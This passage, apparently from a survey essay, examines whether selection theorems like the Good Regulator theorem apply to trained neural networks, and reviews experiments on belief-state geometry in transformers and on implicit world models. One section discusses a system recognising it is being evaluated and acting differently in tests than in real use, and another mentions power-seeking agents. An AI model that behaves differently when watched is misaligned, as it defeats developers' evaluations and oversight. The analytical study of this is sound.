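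Suppose that growls are right either 65% or 85% of the time, and both rates are equally likely beforehand. A network with one weight, its estimate of the reliability, trains on ten past growls, eight of which were right. Gradient descent, run until the fit stops improving, sets the weight to 0.80, and it would do the same after a hundred growls of which eighty were right. But the posterior probability that growls are 85% reliable is 0.61 after the ten growls and 0.99 after the hundred. An ideal learner that now hears one growl on the left should value a ticket on "tiger on the left" at 0.77 with the short record and 0.85 with the long one. If the ticket costs 0.82, the learner should buy it only with the long record. The network values the ticket at 0.80 in both cases, so it doesn't buy.

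With enough data this difference disappears, because the posterior and the weight both settle on one reliability. The weights then hold a fact about how growls behave in general. So the newsletter's conclusion is right, but it hardly needs the theorem, since any network that predicts better than chance has learned something like this. The conclusion also isn't about belief states, because a belief state changes with every growl, while the weights stay the same throughout the round.

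The two readings overlap at one point. Another comment under the post objects that M alone doesn't store the posterior, because meaningfully different systems can lead to the same optimal M. An observer can recover the posterior, up to technicalities, from M and the agent's strategy together. In a network, the activations would hold the count of growls and the weights would hold the rule that turns the count into a bet.

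### Lottery tickets and reachable optima

The comment borrowed its first premise from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained again. On small image-recognition tasks, subnetworks with less than about a fifth of the weights matched the full network's accuracy.

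This falls short of what the argument needs. A winning ticket in their sense makes good decisions only after training, and it only has to match the accuracy of the full network, which may be far from the best possible. The researchers also delete weights themselves, whereas in ordinary training gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. These experiments don't show that a few good subnetworks gradually take over. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues came closer in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020). They found subnetworks that classify images well with their random starting weights, but they had to run a search to find them.

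More recent theory supports the idea that a small network can do the work of a large one. Wang, Luo and colleagues, in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, prove that a large network can be compressed to polylogarithmic width while preserving its learning dynamics. This means that the number of units per layer grows only as a power of the logarithm of the original number. But this doesn't help with optimality either, because if the large network is a mediocre learner, the compressed one will be too.

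The argument works just as well without the tickets, because it only requires that the finished network play nearly optimally, however it got there. Wentworth had doubts about whether selection finds such optima. Eight months after the theorem, in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he wrote that most selection theorems deal with optimality but that he expected the key results to come from *broad* optima, where small changes to the weights do little harm. If everything near an excellent design performs badly, neither evolution nor gradient descent can reach it.

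He hoped that broadness would also explain why a network should have distinct parts, which the comment assumes when it refers to a component that stores information. One of his arguments is that when a part has many internal weights but a narrow interface with the rest of the network, many changes to those weights leave its output unchanged. This is plausible, though he calls it "hand-wavy".

He also gives a mathematical argument, but it seems to have the sign backwards. For two weights, he measures the width of a peak in performance f by the determinant f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂², where f₁₂ is the interaction between the weights, and concludes that the peak is broadest when the interaction is small. But a large determinant means a sharp peak. The area in which performance stays within a small ε of its maximum is 2πε divided by the square root of the determinant. If f₁₁ and f₂₂ both have size 1, the area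 is 6.3ε with no interaction and 14.4ε with an interaction of 0.9. So by this measure, interacting weights give the broader peak, and the case for separate parts has to depend on his other arguments.

The near-optimality premise is hardest to check for the complex, open-ended tasks the comment is about, where its conclusion would matter most.

### The missing price on memory

The theorem requires M to be as small as optimal play allows. Wentworth later called this requirement a "somewhat-artificial information bottleneck". The ordinary loss function measures only errors. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, but it does not penalize the information stored in the activations.

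A small number of units doesn't guarantee a small memory either. For example, a recurrent network might have one memory unit m, which starts at zero. If the network adds 1 for a growl on the left and subtracts 1 for a growl on the right, m is the familiar counter. If it instead replaces m with (m + 1)/2 after a growl on the left and with m/2 after one on the right, the rule is about as simple, but m records the entire sequence. After ten growls m has one of 1,024 values, and a standard 32-bit number can store about two dozen growls this way.

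Later layers can use the counter more easily than the other rule's memory. After four growls under the other rule, m = 0.69 and m = 0.88 both mean that the left leads by two, while m = 0.75 means that the sides are level. Turning these values into good bets takes a jagged function, so gradient descent may well find the counter first. But this only favours memories that are easy to use. A network with a spare unit could hold the counter in one unit and the whole sequence in the other, and bet just as well.

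In 2017 and 2018, researchers argued over whether training compresses information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to classify 12-bit strings and estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the correct answer. Both quantities rose early in training, and then the information about the input slowly fell. They attributed this fall to the randomness in gradient descent and connected it to networks' success on new data.

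Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, traced the fall mostly to the type of unit. The units in the main experiments had outputs between −1 and 1, and the 2017 estimates sorted those outputs into bins. As the weights grow, the outputs crowd towards −1 and 1 and into fewer bins, so the measured information falls. Networks with another common type of unit, whose output has no upper limit, mostly showed no such fall and could do just as well on new data. Taking the randomness out of gradient descent made little difference.

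They also found that when part of the input had nothing to do with the task, the hidden layers did compress that part, even though the layers' total information about the input could keep rising. In the tiger problem, this would be like losing track of the coin under the cloth. But the theorem also requires "left, right" and "right, left" to end up in the same memory state, and this finding doesn't cover that because both growls are relevant to the task.

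Minimal memory might not be desirable. One commenter on the theorem points out that a regulator with only approximate knowledge of what it will face would overfit if it trimmed M to fit that knowledge exactly, and that it should leave some room for cases it hasn't seen. A network trained on a finite sample also has only approximate knowledge of what it will face.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) starts instead from algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A regulator counts as good if it reduces the complexity of the world's output. Low complexity alone doesn't prove that the regulator and the world share information, so the paper gives a probabilistic result, in which better regulation makes it more probable that the regulator shares more information with the world. This conclusion is weaker than Wentworth's, and it covers a deterministic,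 closed system without training. It also doesn't show what form the shared information takes or whether it changes as a belief would.

### How much a finer distinction earns

The comment's fourth premise is that complex tasks make much of the world matter. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an explanatory essay from 2022, gives an example of how this could work. A developer has two prototypes of a floor-mopping robot. One treats whatever its camera shows as the room it is in, so if someone holds up a photograph of another room, it forgets where it was and behaves as if it were in that one. The other remembers its surroundings and moves to get a better view. A developer who tests with photographs will keep the second robot.

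A developer who never tries this has no such reason to prefer it, however large and varied the rooms are. The essay adds that the forgetful design would do well at Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything the player needs. So the variety in the training tasks has to include situations in which remembering more leads to a better action.

Even when they do, the reward for fine distinctions can be tiny. Suppose a network hears growls that indicate the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time and is then offered a ticket on that position at a random price, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. Wentworth's condition on variety holds fully, because some price separates any two posteriors. If the network merges two equally common posteriors and acts on their average, its expected loss per offer is the square of the gap between them, divided by eight. Merging 0.50 with 0.85 loses about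 0.015. But when one side leads by three or four growls, the posteriors are 0.9945 and 0.9990, and merging those loses about 0.0000025, roughly six thousand times less.

Gradient descent therefore pushes the network strongly to separate 0.50 from 0.85, but hardly at all to separate a lead of three from a lead of four. With limited or noisy training, the network may never learn to tell those two leads apart. It can come extremely close to the best possible score with a memory that distinguishes only "probably left", "unsure" and "probably right", plus a few degrees in between. Such a memory would still be a useful kind of model, but it would lack the theorem's exact match between memory states and posteriors.

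The commenter allowed for some of this by claiming only that the memory holds "all and only" the information that has mattered *so far* in training. But "all" and "only" can conflict. Suppose ticket prices are 0.3 and 0.7 early in training and always 0.3 later. Without a penalty on memory use, training doesn't push the network to merge 0.50 and 0.85, so it may keep information that no longer matters. With a penalty, the network should merge them and lose information that once mattered.

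Variety might also come from the agent's own goals. Another reader of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* reasoned that power is the ability to achieve many different goals, so an agent that seeks power must estimate how well it would do in many different games. He wondered whether one could prove that optimally power-seeking agents must model the world if they are penalized for using memory. Wentworth replied that he'd expect that sort of theorem to hold, though perhaps only in partially observable settings. Such a theorem would replace a premise about training data with one about the agent's goals, which isn't obviously easier to establish.

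### Searching for the memory, and a question about tests

One later comment on the theorem suggests searching an agent's full internal state for the part that persists from one moment to the next, rather than assuming that a memory exists. This is a good way to use the theorem on a trained network because it gives a definite prediction. The part that persists should be the same after two histories exactly when they have the same posterior. If the prediction fails, at least one of the theorem's conditions fails too, although the researcher would still have to find out which.

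People have also applied the theorem to questions far from its original setting. A post from August 2025 is titled *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* Model evaluations are tests that developers run on an AI system, often before release. One worry is that a system might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

The theorem applies directly to this worry. Let S be whether the system is in a test or in real use, X what it has read so far, and Y the next request. If some request has a different best response in tests than in real use, an optimal system has to remember any evidence about which of the two it is in. If no request does, a system with minimal memory will discard the evidence, as it would with the coin. But if training doesn't penalize memory, a system may keep the evidence even though it never affected its score. It may also keep the evidence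 for an unrelated reason, for example because a test environment has no working internet connection and the system needs to know that to do its task. So a developer can't conclude from even-handed training alone that the system doesn't know when it is being tested.

Some critics think the theorem's notion of a regulator doesn't fit neural networks. One reply is that alignment researchers are often thinking of possible future systems that would be dangerous, not every network in use now. This defends the researchers' interest in the theorem, but whether those future systems will have separate world models is disputed, and the theorem can't settle that question while its conditions are in doubt.

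*Understanding Selection Theorems* similarly argues that existing selection theorems often start from assumptions that are too narrow and hard to apply, and that people invoke the coherence theorems without checking that their assumptions hold. When the regulator theorem is applied to neural networks, the assumption with the least support is that extra memory is penalized. A theory of inductive bias might support it by showing that gradient descent tends to find memories that merge equivalent histories. About two years into the programme, a reader who thought the original post valuable wrote that research on inductive bias didn't seem to have good applications yet, and that the subject might be too hard for the field then.

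## Transformers trained on next-token prediction and the geometry of belief states

A claim about inductive bias is easiest to test when researchers can work out in advance what a network's memory should hold, as they can when the network is trained only to predict. A researcher designs a small random source with hidden states, trains a network to predict the source's output one symbol at a time, and compares the network's activations with the belief an ideal predictor would hold about the hidden state after the same symbols. Since 2024, researchers at Simplex, an AI safety group, and their collaborators have run such tests on small transformers and found that a linear formula can recover these beliefs from the activations. This bears directly on step 6, the format of the memory.

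### Pasts that predict the same future

Take the actions and rewards out of a POMDP and what remains is a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol, or token, with each move. For each token x, a table T(x) lists the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. A predictor that sees only the tokens and knows the tables updates its belief b, written as a row of probabilities, by

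b′ = b T(x) / (b T(x) 1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. This is the Bayes rule of the tiger problem without the action. Multiplying by one table after another gives the probability of any longer string:

Pr(x₁ x₂ … xₙ | b) = b T(x₁) T(x₂) … T(xₙ) 1

The belief alone therefore determines the probability of every possible continuation. For pure prediction, this replaces step 1.

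Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, reaches a similar result without using hidden states. It treats two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible future, and calls each class of equivalent pasts a causal state. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states predict as well as the whole past, that no smaller set of states can do so, and that they are unique. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states.

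This has the same form as Wentworth's two-stage theorem, with possible futures in place of his possible games. Two different causal states always give different probabilities to some future, so a predictor that must forecast the whole future faces the variety of tasks that his fourth condition requires. Minimal memory is still an extra assumption.

Two pasts can belong to the same causal state but lead to different beliefs about the source's hidden state. For example, if two hidden states give the same distribution over future outputs, one past may make the first state more likely and another the second, even though the predictions from both pasts are the same.

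Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a simple example of why a predictor has to look beyond the next token. Their source repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose a predictor starts reading at an unknown point. If it reads 0 and then 1, the next bit must be the random one. If it reads 1 and then 0, the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next bit is therefore 0 half the time in both cases, but the predictions differ if a 1 arrives. After 0, 1, 1 the next bit must be 0, while after 1, 0, 1 it is random. A predictor that relied only on its memory could not tell these cases apart if it had stored the two earlier pasts as the same memory state.

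### A fractal in the activations

The main experiment in the 2024 paper uses a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

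Mess3 is like a tiger problem in which the tiger sometimes changes doors, so recent tokens count for more than old ones and order matters. If all three states are initially equally likely, the sequence AB gives them probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, while BA gives 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. Counting tokens is therefore not enough to track the belief, and the number of different beliefs keeps growing with the length of the history.

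Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. With any number of states, the shape is called a simplex. Seeing an A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near the A corner, and B and C do the same near their corners. Each further token puts smaller copies inside those copies. The beliefs after every possible sequence form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

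Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences, with a window of ten tokens. At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. In this network the list had 64 numbers. The training data did not include Mess3's hidden states, and the network was trained only to predict the next token.

Afterwards the researchers fed the transformer every possible sequence, recorded the final residual stream, a, and computed the correct belief, b, at every position. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that minimized the sum of ‖b − (Wa + c)‖² over all inputs. This looks for the two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activations that best matches the triangle. The projection showed the fractal, including much of its fine detail. The mean squared error was about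 0.0004, which corresponds to errors of around 0.02 in a probability.

A regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to produce the shape it is fitted to, so the researchers ran checks. When they assigned the fractal's points to the wrong sequences, the regression put everything near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the error hardly changed. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved.

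These checks show that the belief is present in the network, but tests on Mess3 can't show whether the network represents anything beyond its next-token forecast. With the settings above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 b(A), and the same formula holds for B and C. The forecast and the belief therefore contain the same information, so any network that predicts Mess3 well has the belief at its output.

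The linear format is still informative because good prediction alone doesn't guarantee that a linear formula will recover the probabilities this accurately. A transformer's last step treats its activations as logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, whereas the belief is linear in the probabilities themselves.

### Beliefs that differ while the forecast stays the same

The paper's other source, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ, and repeats. If the position in the cycle is known, the next-token forecast is even odds both before and after the first bit, but the belief state changes because the first bit is needed to predict the third. If the starting position is unknown, a predictor can pass through 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast.

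In this case the regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but succeeded on the concatenated activations of all the layers. The researchers then measured the distances between pairs of belief states as the network represented them. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances, while distances between the next-token forecasts accounted for only 31%.

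The first of these figures is less impressive than it looks, because the regression was fitted to reproduce the beliefs, and a high figure largely shows that the fit succeeded. The joined list also has at least 256 numbers for each input, while there are only 2,046 strings of one to ten bits, some of which the source never produces. The paper describes shuffled and held-out checks for Mess3, and running the same checks here would make the case much stronger. Even so, the result is what one would expect if the network kept information for later use and discarded it just before the output.

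### A transformer can reread its past

Shai and colleagues expect this because any difference in the distant future eventually becomes a difference about some next token. For recurrent networks, which carry a fixed memory forward, this amounts to a proof, since a result they cite from computational mechanics implies that such a network can predict as well as possible only if its state holds everything about the past that bears on the future. They call the implication "much less obvious" for transformers and hypothesize that the information is present somewhere across the layers at each position.

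The argument is hard to apply to a transformer because it can still read earlier tokens. In the source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, suppose a transformer treats the pasts 0, 1 and 1, 0 identically because both give even odds for the next token. If the next token is 1, the transformer can reread all three tokens and still make the right forecast. Wentworth's regulator needs a memory only because it loses access to X. A transformer with the full context available doesn't have to store a belief at one position for use at the next.

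A single-layer transformer is the clearest case, because it gains nothing by representing more at a position than its next-token forecast there. Its attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier positions, reads only the raw tokens and their positions, so nothing the layer computes at one position is available to later ones.

With several layers, later positions can read intermediate results from earlier ones, and computing a partial summary once may be easier than redoing the work each time. This would fit the Random-Random-XOR result. It also fits a finding from *Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023), cited by Shai and colleagues, that a single position's activations in a language model carry information about several tokens ahead, most of all in the middle layers. But the argument rests on convenience, and its strength depends on the network's depth and width and on the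 training method.

Sufficiency also does not imply the triangle, just as optimal play did not determine the format of the tiger counter. Shai and colleagues begin their argument for the geometry by noting that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of tokens. All of these models give the same probabilities for possible futures, and those probabilities can be naturally arranged as points in a space that corresponds to beliefs over the states of a smallest possible source. In the string formula, the probability of any future is a weighted sum of the belief's entries, so a belief halfway between two others gives forecasts halfway between theirs. A network that represented futures as plain probabilities would therefore have this geometry.

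A transformer doesn't have to represent belief states linearly to solve a prediction task. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved Random-Random-XOR perfectly without a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite this result and conclude that the linear format in trained networks is an empirical finding about gradient descent.

By a world model they mean the hidden structure of the source, which consists of its states and the tables T(x). They argue that a network must also learn to infer which state the source is in now. The experiments find the result of that inference in the activations, but they do not settle whether the network arrives at it by anything like Bayesian updating, or whether it uses what the regression finds.

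### Attention adds up separate corrections

How a transformer could follow Bayes' rule is also a puzzle, because the rule computes each belief from the one before. A four-layer network can pass a running belief through only about four such steps, and the sequences were ten tokens long. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead.

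Attention can only add up contributions from earlier tokens, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore asked what the belief update would look like if each token had to make its correction separately. Their answer starts from π, the belief before any tokens, and adds one term for each token zₛ up to the present position d:

r = π + Σₛ [ Pr(state now | zₛ) − π ]

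In one setting, each token matches the source's state 60% of the time, and the source stays in the same state with probability 0.7 at each step. A new A token raises the probability of state A by 0.267, from 0.333 to 0.6, and this correction is multiplied by 0.55 at each later step. Summing these corrections gives an estimate that stays close to the Bayesian belief for short, mixed sequences but becomes overconfident when tokens agree.

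| Tokens so far | Probability of state A by Bayes' rule | By adding separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, then B | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A, A, A | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| A, many times over | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The trained networks matched the theory in several respects. A token's attention weight depended almost entirely on how far back the token was, and it fell with distance at the predicted rate (in this setting, by a factor of 0.55 per step). Each token's contribution pointed towards one of three corners of a triangle. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the belief fractal and closely resembled the one predicted for the sum of these contributions. The second half of the layer, which works on each position separately, then stretched and compressed this fractal into the belief fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues found these patterns mainly by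 plotting the directions in which the activations varied most, which is a harder test than fitting a regression to the beliefs.

The theory also correctly predicted when a network with one attention head would fail. If the source changes state more than two thirds of the time, seeing an A makes state A less likely one step later and more likely again two steps later. The correction therefore has to alternate in sign, which the weights of a single attention head can't do. Networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed both problems.

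The match after attention was close when tokens were right between 20% and 60% of the time and got worse outside that range. The network's starting representations of the first two tokens in a sequence also pointed the opposite way from the prediction. Since these networks had one layer and Mess3 beliefs amount to next-token forecasts, the experiment can't show whether transformers keep information for later. It does show that architecture affects the format of the representation, since halfway through this network the representation has a different shape from the belief triangle.

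### Several hidden variables at once

Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that a belief over the hidden states behind natural language, or even a realistic board game, would need more dimensions than any residual stream has. A belief can be represented with far fewer numbers if the world consists of independent parts. In the tiger game with the coin, the full belief assigns probabilities to four states and takes three numbers, since the probabilities sum to one. But the tiger and the coin are independent, so the probability of "tiger left" and the probability of "heads" are enough to calculate all four. With ten independent variables of three states each, the full belief takes 59,048 numbers and the separate beliefs take 20.

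Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers learn one joint belief over several sources or a separate belief about each. They ran five small sources, three of them Mess3, and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. Individual tokens gave no indication that they combined several outputs. The joint belief over all five sources varies in 242 dimensions, while the five separate beliefs together vary in 10.

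At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The number fell to 11 and stayed there, whereas the full belief would have needed 135. Regressions recovered the belief about each of the five sources, in five sets of directions nearly at right angles to one another. Widening the residual stream from 120 dimensions to 480 made little difference, so lack of room did not cause this pattern. Narrow simple recurrent networks showed a similar pattern, but it became less distinct as the networks got wider.

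The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. A random token is noise for all five sources, and a predictor can't tell which tokens are random, so the five beliefs become linked and tracking them separately loses useful information. Yet at every noise level, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they gradually expanded and recovered the lost accuracy.

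This is the kind of evidence the 2021 argument lacked, since it shows that training favors compact memory even without an explicit penalty. But training can compress memory more than a selection theorem allows. Suppose that two hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. After one history they are independent, and after another they are certain to match. The belief about each bit taken separately is the same in both cases, so a network that keeps only those separate beliefs merges histories it should distinguish. Step 4 then fails, at least early in training.

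The evidence for step 5 is also partial. The dimension count covers only 95% of the variation, so the rest could contain faint traces of other information about the past, such as the order of tokens when that order no longer matters. And in these experiments, as Shai and colleagues point out, the belief about each source corresponds exactly to the forecast for its part of the next token, so the experiments don't test for information beyond that forecast.

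### Cases left out of training

Analyzing the ideal predictor shows what a well-trained network should do with the kinds of history it trained on. The analysis doesn't cover histories missing from the training data, as Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) point out in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They designed an experiment to separate the two cases.

Their text consists of groups of three tokens in random order. One token stands for a cause, which is + or −, and the other two stand for effects that each match the cause with probability p. The text has three "contexts", which use different symbols and set p to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. When both effects come first, the network has to infer the cause from them. For p = 0.8, one + effect makes a + cause 80% likely, two make it 94% likely, and one of each leaves it at 50%. In one context, the researchers removed from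 training every case that required predicting the cause from both effects. They trained 45 networks, each with only 4,051 weights.

On the missing cases, the networks' error was about ten times their overall error but still far below that of a random baseline. Their handling of evidence in the other two contexts had largely carried over. A theorem about optimal prediction can't establish this result, because a network could be perfect on its training data and make any prediction on the missing cases. Mohammadpour and Franke attribute the carryover to the networks having similar representations for tokens that played the same role in different contexts, so the same mechanism worked on all of them.

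The network represents the sign of the evidence separately from its confidence, which isn't what a textbook on Bayesian inference would suggest. Just after attention, one direction in the activations encodes which way the evidence points. It takes only three values (+, − and undecided) and is the same after one + effect as after two. The forecast rises from 80% after one effect to 94% after two because the activation vector as a whole gets shorter. The network's final normalization step divides by a measure of that length, so a shorter vector gives a more confident forecast. In the context with missing cases, the vector shrank by only about two thirds of the usual amount, and the forecasts were correspondingly too cautious.

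Mohammadpour and Franke also pushed the activations along the evidence direction, and the forecasts for the cause and the unseen effect moved together, much as Bayes' rule requires. With p = 0.8, for example, raising the probability of a + cause to 0.8 should raise the probability of a + effect to 0.68. This addresses the second half of step 6, whether the system uses the belief, at least for a tiny network and a simple task.

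### Watching agents interact

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the work on separate beliefs to agents that influence each other. Two simulated agents take turns, each responding to the other's last action according to its own hidden state, while a transformer learns to predict the sequence of actions. An observer who sees every action can still track the agents separately if its beliefs about their hidden states were independent to begin with, because those beliefs then stay independent. Ehrlich and colleagues prove this, and also that any joint process can be described as agents interacting in this way.

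The trained transformers represented a separate belief for each agent, and linear regressions recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence of tokens. The next-token prediction moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the substituted belief. This method did not work for every process they tried.

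In another experiment, up to five agents passed messages around a circle. With five agents, it takes 124 dimensions to cover 95% of the variation in the ideal joint belief. The networks used only about as many dimensions as the separate beliefs require, roughly one eleventh as many as the joint belief.

The saving in dimensions depends on observing every agent's actions. When the researchers hid one agent's actions in another two-agent process, the ideal belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because uncertainty about the hidden actions ties the two agents' states together. The networks' activations also spread, from 16 dimensions on average to 27. Most text records only part of what the people in it do, so we shouldn't expect a language model's beliefs about them to separate so neatly.

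### Evidence from large language models

The process that generates ordinary text is unknown, so nobody can compute the ideal belief and compare it with a language model's activations. Jerpelea (2026, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*) got around this by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, write 400,000 short documents while nudging its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden variable, and it occasionally switched to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer, with 110 million weights, on the documents and looked for the belief about which direction was active.

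The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, and its top guess was right 58% of the time, against 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was made. A control network, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions, had no ring to learn but still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the signal therefore comes from recognizing the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of how the variable moves. Jerpelea also found that the network's average activations for the eight states followed the order of the ring more closely than any of the 2,519 other possible orders, while the control network showed no such pattern.

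The evidence for full-sized pretrained models consists of isolated cases. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues gave a language model a series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. According to Jerpelea's summary, the model tracked the distribution's mean and variance and adapted when they changed. These estimates are beliefs in a useful sense, but they are about numbers in a prompt.

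In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched more broadly in Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into thousands of features, each active only some of the time. Levinson grouped features that lie in similar directions and found thirteen groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. A triangle alone proves little, because three unrelated features could cover its corners without the network representing any mixture between them. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's full position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did.

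Five of the thirteen groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, one using points near the corners and the other using points in the interior. According to the paper's text and results table, none of the three randomly assembled comparison groups passed, but according to the table's caption, one did. Two of the thirteen passed both versions, but the meaning of their corners was too unclear for Levinson to test whether changing the activations changed the text as expected. The group that responded best to such changes seems to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. It passed near the corners but failed in the interior, which Levinson considers the more informative version. He presents the findings as preliminary.

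## Sequence models that predict well without the expected world model

In the belief-geometry experiments, researchers could compute the ideal belief and look for it in the activations. Researchers can also test a network without examining its activations, by comparing its predictions after different histories. Keyon Vafa and his co-authors did this in 2024 and 2025 and found networks that predicted almost perfectly in ordinary use, but whose predictions, taken together, were inconsistent with the world that had produced the data.

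### Worlds where the belief is a single state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, study worlds without chance or hidden information. Each world is a deterministic finite automaton, with a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives a single next state or marks the token as illegal. In a board game, the states are positions and the tokens are moves. An observer who knows the rules and has read the whole history always knows the state, so the observer's belief puts probability 1 on it.

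Two histories are equivalent if they allow exactly the same continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, the smallest automaton for a given set of rules has one state for each class of equivalent histories. These classes are analogous to the causal states in computational mechanics.

Vafa and colleagues define a network as recovering the world if, after every legal history, the continuations it can generate are exactly the legal ones. They prove that this happens if and only if the network allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal history. A continuation is legal when each of its tokens is legal in its turn, so a network that is always right about the next token is also right about longer continuations.

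A network can be nearly right about the next token without representing the state at all. The paper's example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop disks until the board is full. A model that gives each column probability 1/7 at every move has no memory, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full. If the players choose at random among the open columns, 1/7 each is also the ideal forecast whenever no column is full.

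### Treating equivalent histories alike and different ones differently

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, and count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. To compute their compression score, they take pairs of histories that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations from the network after one history, and check whether the network also accepts all 30 after the other. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

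The distinction scores cover pairs of histories that lead to different states. For each pair, the researchers look at the shortest continuations that are legal after one history and illegal after the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts only after the history where they are legal. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

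The compression and distinction tests are behavioural versions of step 5 (memory merges histories with the same belief) and step 4 (memory separates histories with different beliefs), respectively. A network that fails the compression test can't have merged the two histories, since identical memories would give identical predictions from then on, but a network that passes may still have stored both in full. Passing the distinction test proves that the network keeps the histories apart, but failing it doesn't prove that the network has merged them, because it may store the difference without using it.

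### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment represents Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The state is the current intersection together with the destination, so there are about 21 million states. One transformer trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths randomly changed to simulate traffic, and a third on random walks.

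All three did very well by the usual standards. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated were valid. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, correctly identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

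The new measures gave a different picture. The last three columns of the table show the results when the researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
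| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Detours had little effect on the random-walk network until they became very frequent. When 75% of turns were replaced, 74% of its routes were valid. That fell to 51% when the researchers always used the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever possible, and invented a street only when a generated route required one. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. When the researchers instead introduced errors into correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one,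 so scattered errors alone don't explain the result.

The compression test is strict enough that rare errors can produce a low score. Suppose that after the second route a network rejects each turn with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently. Thirty continuations of 40 turns contain 1,200 turns, so the pair passes only 30% of the time. The random-walk network scores 100% if the test covers only the next turn, and 50% with full continuations. The 1% cut-off is also a choice made in designing the test. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this line of work with a method that avoids such thresholds, on the grounds that they are sensitive.

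### Low average loss and correctness on every history

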